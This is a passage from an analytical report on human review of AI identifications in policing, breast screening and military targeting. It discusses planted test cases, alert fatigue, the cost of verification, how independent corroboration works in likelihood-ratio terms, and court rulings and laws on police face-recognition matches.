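In the Robert Williams case, the person who reviewed Jennifer Coulson's work saw only the candidate she had chosen. A blind reviewer would have received the probe image and the whole candidate list, without knowing whom she had picked or whether she had picked anyone. When the law requires two people to confirm a match, as the European Union's does, the second person also adds less if he already knows the first person's answer. But even a blind reviewer can be misled by the same lookalike.

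### Planted errors

Airports use planted cases to keep screeners alert. Threat image projection, which many countries require, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to decide who needs more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched screens of similar letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared on a tenth of the ordinary screens. The students found 68.0% of the targets on those screens. This rose to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms, when the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. The extra screens added about a third to the work. A further experiment suggested that the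 benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

In another version, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and students became no better at finding the other. Planted cases therefore have to resemble the errors people need to catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

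When a person checks the software's identifications, the rare target is the software's mistake. A supervisor could slip known false matches into a detective's queue and withdraw any the detective accepted before anyone could act on them. This would measure *c*, the share of wrong identifications that operators stop, which police forces otherwise have little way of knowing. But practice at spotting lookalikes would probably not help anyone notice that a building's record was ten years old. Operators would need practice with planted outdated records for that.

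### How the steps stop working

Staff who see the same warning repeatedly learn to dismiss it, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Clinicians ignore many of the warnings from prescribing software, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). These warnings are based on fixed rules about drugs, not AI identifications, but they interrupt people in the same way. Alerts can still work, since almost all of the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing.

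People can also have good reasons to dismiss an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reasons included planning to repeat the measurement or discuss the matter with the patient. The researchers took these as signs that the doctors had understood the advice and had good grounds to wait. But people can click a reason on a menu even if it isn't their real one, so sensible choices aren't proof of careful thought.

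Deadlines also weaken these steps, as when commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old target records before the Minab strike. Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure generally makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues found that it did for pathologists, and they cite one study that found the same and another that found the reverse.

An organisation may keep a step that no longer works because the step looks careful. Penn State describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed flagged by AI. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, even though they still missed the bleed. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice would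 take longer but reduce legal liability. Hospitals therefore have a reason to require the first reading even if it does not make diagnoses more accurate.

One answer to fatigue is a step that people cannot easily dismiss. In a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly 2,000 clinicians received either the usual intervention or a "nearly hard stop" when they tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these stops, compared with 13.5% of the usual interventions, according to Penn Medicine.

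### What a step costs

The time spent for each additional error caught depends heavily on how often the software is wrong:

minutes per extra error caught = minutes added per case ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × rise in the share caught)

In this invented example, a step adds two minutes to each of 1,000 cases. With the step, operators stop 70% of wrong identifications instead of 50%, but they also reject another 1% of the right ones.

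| | 10% of outputs are wrong | 0.5% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifications | 100 | 5 |
| Extra errors caught | 20 | 1 |
| Minutes per extra error caught | 100 | 2,000 |
| Right identifications newly rejected | 9 | about 10 |

At the lower error rate, preventing one mistake takes about 33 hours of work. For a police force, this is still a small amount of time compared with the days or months that some wrongly identified people have spent in jail. A detective who wrongly rejects a match can also return to it if other evidence turns up.

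Breast screening is different because two more minutes would make a reading nearly six times as long, given that readers at Nottingham took a median of 25 seconds over an examination without marks. Rejecting ten correct identifications to avoid one wrong one could also mean missing ten cancers to spare one healthy woman a further test.

The example may overstate the step's benefit at the lower rate, because it assumes that operators remain equally attentive when errors are rare. A hospital or police force could save time by requiring the step only for low-confidence outputs, but it would then miss the software's confident errors.

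### When delay is dangerous

The review board stopped the Philadelphia trial early because four patients suffered delays in treatment they needed immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. The hard stop led to about 85 more dropped orders than the usual intervention would have at the same number of alerts. Those 85 orders cannot be compared directly with the four delays, because many of the drug combinations might have done no harm.

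In combat there may be no time for an extra step, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

Supporters of friction can reply that organisations should reserve it for irreversible actions. A radiologist can recall a woman for another test with little extra procedure, while an arrest or a planned strike should require an independent judgement first. Staff who meet the step only occasionally are also less likely to tire of it. Many of these actions are not urgent. The school at Minab had been in the same place for years. The investigator in Jacksonville Beach applied for a warrant more than seven months after receiving the search result on Dillon, so an hour spent listing the features of the man in the footage would have delayed nothing important.

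This reply does not cover decisions that are both urgent and irreversible. The Patriot crew could not undo the shootdown, but they also could not have undone a failure to fire at a real missile. For such decisions, the friction has to come earlier, when the armed force sets the software's criteria, chooses between automatic and manual fire, and trains its crews with planted false alarms.

Requiring these steps only for actions without a deadline also gives people a reason to invent deadlines. Planners who want to finish a target list can call every site urgent. Someone not responsible for finishing the list should therefore decide which targets qualify as urgent and record how often the exception is used.

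## Independent corroboration: what counts and what the rules require

A detective who lists the culprit's features before opening a search result will make a fairer comparison, but a close lookalike can still pass it. To learn whether the man in the licence photograph committed the theft, the detective needs a different kind of evidence, such as a record of where the man was that day. Some courts and lawmakers now require corroboration before police act on a face match, but they rarely define it, and officers have often offered a second look at the same two photographs as corroboration.

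### When evidence is independent

Evidence corroborates an identification to the extent that it is likelier if the identification is right than if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the identification is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the identification is correct.

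The second probability in the formula is easy to get wrong because the software chooses candidates who look like the culprit. Evidence that depends on looks is therefore nearly as likely for an innocent candidate as for the culprit. Evidence is independent of the search if it does not come from the software's output and if the way the software chooses people does not make an innocent candidate more likely to produce it.

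The choice of gallery matters for the same reason. If police search a gallery of arrest photographs, every candidate has an arrest record, so a suspect's record has a ratio of 1 and does not corroborate the match. Living in the city adds little support if the gallery holds mostly local people, but it would add a lot if the software had searched the whole internet.

### Why a lineup built on a search adds little

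In a lineup, police place the suspect among several fillers, people they know to be innocent. If there are five fillers, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect about one time in six. This protects an innocent suspect as long as he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. Police often choose fillers who fit the witness's description, such as a heavy man in his thirties with a beard. A face search picks out a suspect by the details of his face, so he may be the only person in the lineup who closely resembles the culprit.

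In the earlier example of a gallery of 10 million people, a search returned an average of 0.45 correct matches and 10 wrong ones, so about 4% of matches were correct. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, gave a similar estimate in 2020, saying the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

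Suppose, using invented figures, witnesses pick the culprit from a lineup 80% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if he has no special resemblance to the culprit, and 60% of the time if he is a lookalike.

| | Odds after the witness picks the suspect | Chance that the suspect is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lineup | 0.45 × 80 to 10 × 10, or 36 to 100 | about 26% |
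| Lineup with a lookalike | 0.45 × 80 to 10 × 60, or 36 to 600 | about 6% |

The witness may be equally honest and certain in both rows, but the pick multiplies the odds by eight in an ordinary lineup and by only one and a third when the software supplied the suspect.

Lineup researchers had reached a related conclusion without considering face searches. In *Eyewitness Identification* (2015), Gary Wells, Yueran Yang and Laura Smalarz applied Bayes' theorem to data from many published experiments and found that even modest changes in how often the suspect is guilty could affect the reliability of identifications more than the changes in lineup procedure that psychologists usually study. In 2020, Wells and other researchers recommended that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before putting that person in a lineup.

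That advice would spare many innocent candidates a lineup, but it would not make the lineup itself more reliable. If other evidence had already raised the probability to 50%, a pick from an ordinary lineup would raise it to 89%, but a pick from a lineup with a lookalike would raise it only to 57%.

Police could try to restore the protection by using lookalikes as fillers too. Witnesses might then pick an innocent suspect only 12% of the time, but they would also have more trouble recognising the culprit. If they picked the culprit 50% of the time, a pick would raise the probability that the suspect is the culprit from 4% to about 16%. Even this increase requires a witness who saw the crime. The security contractor in the Robert Williams case had seen only the footage, so her choice was one more comparison of the still with a photograph.

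### Alibis, phones, number plates and second opinions

The same test applies to other evidence. The table starts again from 4%. The rates for a second officer come from volunteers who saw a "same" label in the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues. The other rates are invented.

| Finding | Chance if the match is right | Chance if it is wrong | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
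| Solid alibi | 1% | 40% | 0.1% |
| No alibi | 99% | 60% | 7% |
| Phone near the scene, owner lives 300 miles away | 60% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Phone near the scene, owner works next door | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Plate reader recorded the car nearby, owner lives 300 miles away | 20% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Plate readers have no record of the car | 80% | 99.9% | 3% |
| Second officer thinks the faces match | 72% | 25% | 11% |
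| Second algorithm returns the same person | 90% | 30% | 12% |

Having an alibi is much stronger evidence of innocence than lacking one is of guilt, because many people cannot prove where they were on an ordinary evening months ago. A timed card payment is a stronger alibi than a relative's word, because relatives sometimes vouch for guilty people.

Phone location evidence can range from nearly worthless to nearly decisive, depending on where the person would have been anyway. It can also be hard to get, because since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) American police have generally needed a warrant for a person's past phone locations, and a warrant requires probable cause. A detective with only a face match may not have probable cause, and so may be unable to get the location data that would establish it. Without a warrant, the detective can still use location data the candidate volunteers,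 ask an employer for a timesheet, read public social media posts or check the candidate's height.

Plate-reader evidence follows the opposite pattern to alibis. A record of a car near the scene is strong evidence against someone who lives far away, but the lack of one means little, as in Robert Dillon's case.

The 11% for a second officer is probably too generous, because a large search can return closer lookalikes than the volunteers saw.

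Agreement from a second algorithm may add little, because both algorithms compare the same blurred still with the same face, and whatever makes one score two people as similar may affect the other too. If the second algorithm's errors were independent of the first's and it wrongly accepted one stranger in a million, its agreement would be enough to confirm the match. Disagreement is more useful, as a warning that is easy to obtain. One of Michigan's two algorithms returned 243 candidates, and Robert Williams was not among them.

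Weak pieces of evidence can add up if they do not share a source. Three facts that each have a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability from 4% to about 85%. If all three came from one informant's guess, they would count once and raise it only to about 18%.

### What the rules forbid

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams bars police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face search lead and a lineup, the sequence that led to his arrest. Police also may not put someone in a lineup because of a face search unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The settlement required an audit of earlier cases in which police had used face recognition to get arrest warrants, and a federal court can enforce its terms for four years.

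Indiana's corroboration rule applies only to lineups. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who have used facial recognition software to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup without "other evidence" to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

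The section does not require the other evidence to be independent of the search or to have any particular strength, so an officer might argue that his own comparison of the photographs is enough. The section also does not cover a detective who skips the lineup and applies for a warrant based on the match, though he still needs probable cause under the Constitution.

In New Jersey, a legislative committee advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Migueis (2026), in *License Plate Tracking and Police AI*, listed it in October among several police technology bills before lawmakers. A limit on warrants applies at a later stage than Indiana's rule. If the bill limited only warrants, police could still hold a lineup based on a match alone, which could contaminate a witness's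 memory before any judge saw the case.

Two other New Jersey bills call for study first. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 759* (2026), introduced in January, would have the attorney general study police use of face recognition and recommend a statewide policy. The other bill would order similar work on artificial intelligence in policing, including AI-written police reports. Janoski (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that the sponsors want to understand how police use the technology before choosing restrictions.

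The European Union's AI Act requires human checks rather than further evidence for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person who ran the search.

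The two-person rule has wide exceptions. It does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although these authorities are among the most likely users of the systems it covers. A separate article bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a search of recorded footage. The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

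A second reviewer can catch careless errors, but both reviewers would be comparing the same faces, as the detectives did in the Kimberlee Williams case. If one reviewer's agreement raises the probability that the match is correct to 11%, a second reviewer's agreement would raise it to about 27% if their errors were independent. It would stay at 11% if any resemblance that fooled one would also fool the other.

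Other proposals forbid only arrests based solely on a match. Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading* describes one from 2024. Critics of the bill, including several men wrongly arrested after face searches, thought it still gave police too much leeway.

| | Arrest on a match alone | Lineup on a match alone | Arrest on a match and a lineup |
|---|---|---|---|
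| Detroit settlement | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Indiana law | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden only if nothing else justified the lineup |
| California's 2024 bill | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, where no waiver applies | Forbidden | Allowed once two people confirm the match | Allowed once two people confirm the match |

The last column matters most, because a tainted lineup or other witness identification preceded at least half of the arrests on the ACLU's April 2026 list. A ban on arrests based solely on a match would probably not have prevented those arrests.

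### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

American judges have also begun to say what the Constitution requires. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, which made four uncorroborated arrests after face searches, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The complaint alleges that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition, although department policy treated search results only as leads.

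On 6 November 2026 the federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech, citing Reuters. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity shields officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation.

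Kilmer had obtained a warrant, which often protects an officer. But Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained it if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. An officer therefore cannot rely on a warrant if he withheld facts the judge needed.

The ruling matters because it exposes an individual detective to a claim for damages, whereas a breach of department policy may bring only discipline. But its reach is limited. At this stage a court generally takes the complaint's allegations as true, so Kilmer could still win at trial, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. Meredith was also ruling on an arrest made without any corroboration. An officer who had added a lineup could argue that his case was different, and a later judge could not use the ruling to decide whether that lineup was worth a ratio of eight or of one and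 a third.

### *State v. Tolbert*

A murder case in Cleveland is a harder test because the police had much more than a match. On the night of 14 February 2024, a man in a dark tracksuit shot Blake Story twice in the street. Before the shooting, city cameras had shown the gunman near an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street, and he went back towards it afterwards. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man leave the area of the building and go to a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's.

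Detectives sent stills from the shop's footage to the regional fusion center, which shares intelligence between police agencies. The center ran them through Clearview, which returned at least eight candidate photographs. In an email, the center called Qeyeon Tolbert a "likely match". The detectives learned that he was on parole at apartment 1 of 403 East 152nd Street, and they compared the stills with other pictures of him. A judge signed a warrant to search the apartment that day. Officers found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, according to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Tolbert* (2025).

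One detective testified that the comparison with other pictures independently verified the match. By the definition used here, it added little, because Clearview had chosen Tolbert for his resemblance to the man in the shop. Tolbert's address was far stronger evidence, because Clearview searches more than 70 billion images from the internet, and an innocent lookalike found among them would almost never live in the building the man had just left. The address would be weaker evidence if the center's analyst had picked Tolbert over the other candidates because of where he lived. Tolbert's lawyers disputed the parole record, arguing that a state database report did not list the apartment.

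But the address could confirm only that Tolbert was the man in the shop. The identification of that man as the gunman depended on his clothes, build, walk and connection to the building. The detectives had noticed him because they were already watching that building, so his living there could not count again as evidence that he had fired the gun. The defence added that footage from the night of the shooting showed the suspect entering and leaving number 363, not number 403.

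The judge who signed the warrant was not told most of this. In the affidavit, Detective Michael Legg wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates or Clearview's warning that results were only leads. At a hearing in January 2025, the trial judge compared the center to an anonymous informant whose tip came with an admission that it was unreliable, and excluded all evidence from the search.

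The appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back because the trial judge had skipped the required findings. It did not decide whether a face match can support a warrant. American courts ask whether the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and whether the rest of the affidavit would still establish probable cause. An omission can count as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead or recklessly ignored the risk that it would. Ohio courts also ask whether an officer presented a significant inference of his own as fact, which keeps the judge from making that judgement.

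The trial court then suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed again. In a brief filed in April 2026, the ACLU and other groups argue that the word "identification" was false because the center had offered only a likely match. They compare it with *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a Pennsylvania case in which an officer wrote that a witness had "recognized" the suspect, though the witness had said only that the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the attacker. A federal court found the officer's wording misleading. The second appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

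The ACLU also contends that the remaining facts could not have justified the search, but that is less clear. The detectives had watched a man who resembled the gunman go in and out of the front entrance of the apartment they wanted to search. A judge who knew about the eight candidates and the disclaimer might still have signed the warrant.

### Detroit since the settlement

There is little evidence about whether these rules work. The best available figure is a 91% fall in Detroit's face searches since 2023, which OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* links to policy changes and the 2024 settlement. The figure comes from an AI-generated summary that mentions three wrongful arrests but states that nobody has reported any harm, so it needs checking against the city's own records.

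If the figure is right, the rules may have discouraged officers from searching at all. A detective who knows he will need other evidence has less reason to submit a hopeless image. But the comparison starts in 2023, before the settlement, so earlier policy changes or the publicity about Porcha Woodruff's arrest could explain much of the fall.

A fall in searches also doesn't measure how officers treat the results they still receive. If the remaining searches were no better chosen than the old ones, Detroit would have 91% fewer leads, both true and false. The city would need to publish how many leads officers dropped, what evidence supported each arrest, and how many cases collapsed. Counting wrongful arrests would take too long to be useful on its own, because Detroit had three known cases in about five years and a few years without another could easily be luck.

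Indiana's law is too recent for a useful comparison, and no one appears to have published one. Researchers could compare lineups that followed face searches in Indiana with those in neighbouring states, if police recorded which lineups began with a search.

### Culprits whom the rules might protect

Prosecutors in the Tolbert case said they could not obtain a murder conviction without the suppressed evidence, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*. This is the most serious kind of harm that a rule about face searches can cause. However, the trial court excluded the evidence because of what the detective had told the judge, not because a rule forbade him to investigate the match, and he could have been candid with the judge in a few sentences.

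A corroboration requirement can prevent the arrest of a guilty person, because police cannot always find independent evidence. Suppose they find it for 70% of culprits and, by coincidence, for 2% of innocent candidates. The table shows how many arrests would follow from 100 leads at two accuracy rates from the earlier examples, 31% for the older algorithm searching a gallery of a million people and 96% for a leading algorithm with excellent images.

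| Share of leads that are right | Culprits arrested without the rule | Culprits arrested with it | Innocent people arrested without the rule | Innocent people arrested with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 31 | 22 | 69 | about 1 |
| 96% | 96 | 67 | 4 | about 0.1 |

When 31% of leads are right, police following the rule give up nine culprits to spare about 68 innocent people. When 96% are right, they give up 29 culprits to spare about four. The case for the rule therefore weakens as the software improves, and a police force that submitted only sharp images to the best algorithm could reasonably object to it.

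Few forces can know that they qualify without reliable error rates for surveillance stills. The police may still catch the 29 culprits, because they have their names and can wait for a phone record, a second offence or a fingerprint, whereas a person arrested by mistake has already been harmed.

A complete ban on face recognition would also give up the leads it produces. An official named Bakke told Minnesota legislators that an outright ban "deprives the public and victims of the benefits of this technology". His office requires corroboration of any identification and does not accept a match as probable cause, the Minnesota House reports. Requiring corroboration is a compromise between a ban and allowing arrests on a match alone, but only if the corroboration is real.

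Rules that ask for "other evidence" or forbid reliance "solely" on a match are easy to satisfy without real corroboration. A past arrest, a home in the same city and a detective's opinion of the photographs all count as other evidence. In a search of local arrest photographs, the first two might apply to every innocent candidate on the list. A stricter rule could require the detective to write down how he found each item and roughly how likely he would be to find the same thing for an innocent lookalike. If he concludes that the item would fit most of the other candidates too, it is not corroboration.

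### Searches that judges never hear about

None of these rules can work if the search stays hidden. According to the ACLU, The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used face recognition, and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Tolbert's case had a suppression hearing only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search.

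Officers can leave an algorithmic search out of a report without writing anything false. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of officers writing that they "identified the suspect vehicle" after reviewing footage and investigating further. By the time the defence receives the file, the case may rest on evidence found later, such as property or a confession, and nothing in the file shows that an algorithm linked the defendant to the crime.

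A judge may need to know about a lead even when police have better evidence, because the search that produced the lead changes the value of some other evidence, such as a lineup, though not of a fingerprint. In the earlier example, a judge who believed that police had found the suspect in the ordinary way would put the chance of guilt at 26% after the witness's choice, when it was really 6%. She could not correct this error by carefully reading an affidavit that left out the search.

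Clearview's disclaimer may encourage concealment. In its report in the Tolbert case, Clearview instructed police to verify any identification, but also to keep the document within the agency and not to use the results in "any court filing". A detective who followed this literally could act on the result but could not tell the judge about it. The trial court held that a warrant application is a court filing, which the state disputes on appeal. The safer reading would be that if a result is too unreliable to mention to a judge, police should not secretly base a warrant on it either.

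Disclosure also has to include how many candidates the software returned, what the probe image looked like and whether anyone edited it, because the software's name alone is of little use to a defendant. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that a defendant was entitled to this kind of information. Fan (2025), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, proposes notice and disclosure before trial, and expert witnesses to teach juries that such identifications can be wrong. These measures would help defendants who reach trial, but many plead guilty or spend months in jail first.

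Jones would require a warrant for the face search itself, which would involve a judge earlier. A court would then have a record that the search took place, whatever the police wrote later. The requirement would cause delay, and a judge who approved the search would still have to examine separately whether its result justified an arrest.

### Biopsies and second intelligence sources

Medicine already has a good version of this requirement. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, doctors take a tissue sample, and a pathologist checks it for cancer cells. A second radiologist's agreement with the mark is not enough to justify removing the breast. The sample provides independent evidence because the software may determine where the needle goes but does not affect what the tissue contains.

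In the German screening study, about 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer. Suppose, using invented rates, that a biopsy is positive in 95% of women with cancer and 1% of women without it. A positive result would then be 95 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without, and would raise the probability of cancer from 38% to about 98%. A negative result would lower it to about 3%. Part of the remaining risk is that the needle missed the tumour, so a doctor may repeat the biopsy if the image is very suspicious.

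A biopsy is not automatically independent of the AI's reading of the mammogram. A pathologist who knows that the software gave the image its highest score may read an ambiguous sample as cancer, and a pathologist who uses AI to examine the tissue adds another system whose errors somebody has to check. A second radiologist or program reading the same mammogram relies on the same evidence as the first, much like a detective's colleague who looks at the same photographs.

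For a military target, the equivalent of a biopsy is a second intelligence source that learned about the target in another way. Counting sources is not enough, since two databases may share an entry because one copied the other, and an informant may be repeating what he heard from an officer who had read the file. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. Likewise, if a system lists a man as a militant because of his phone's contacts, an intercepted call from that phone may be weak evidence of who is carrying it now.

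Here too, evidence corroborates an identification only if it would look different were the identification wrong. At Minab, another review of the old record would have returned "naval base" either way, but a recent satellite image or business listing could have revealed the school.

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but they do not set a minimum number of sources. An army could set one for planned strikes on fixed sites, and require that at least one source be recent and not derive from the database that supplied the target. This would delay or prevent some strikes on real military sites, as corroboration rules do with arrests. A crew with a minute to identify an incoming missile could not wait for a second source, unless the armed force had already built one into the system. Patriot, for example, sends a radio query that friendly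 aircraft are meant to answer, though it received no reply from the British Tornado in 2003.
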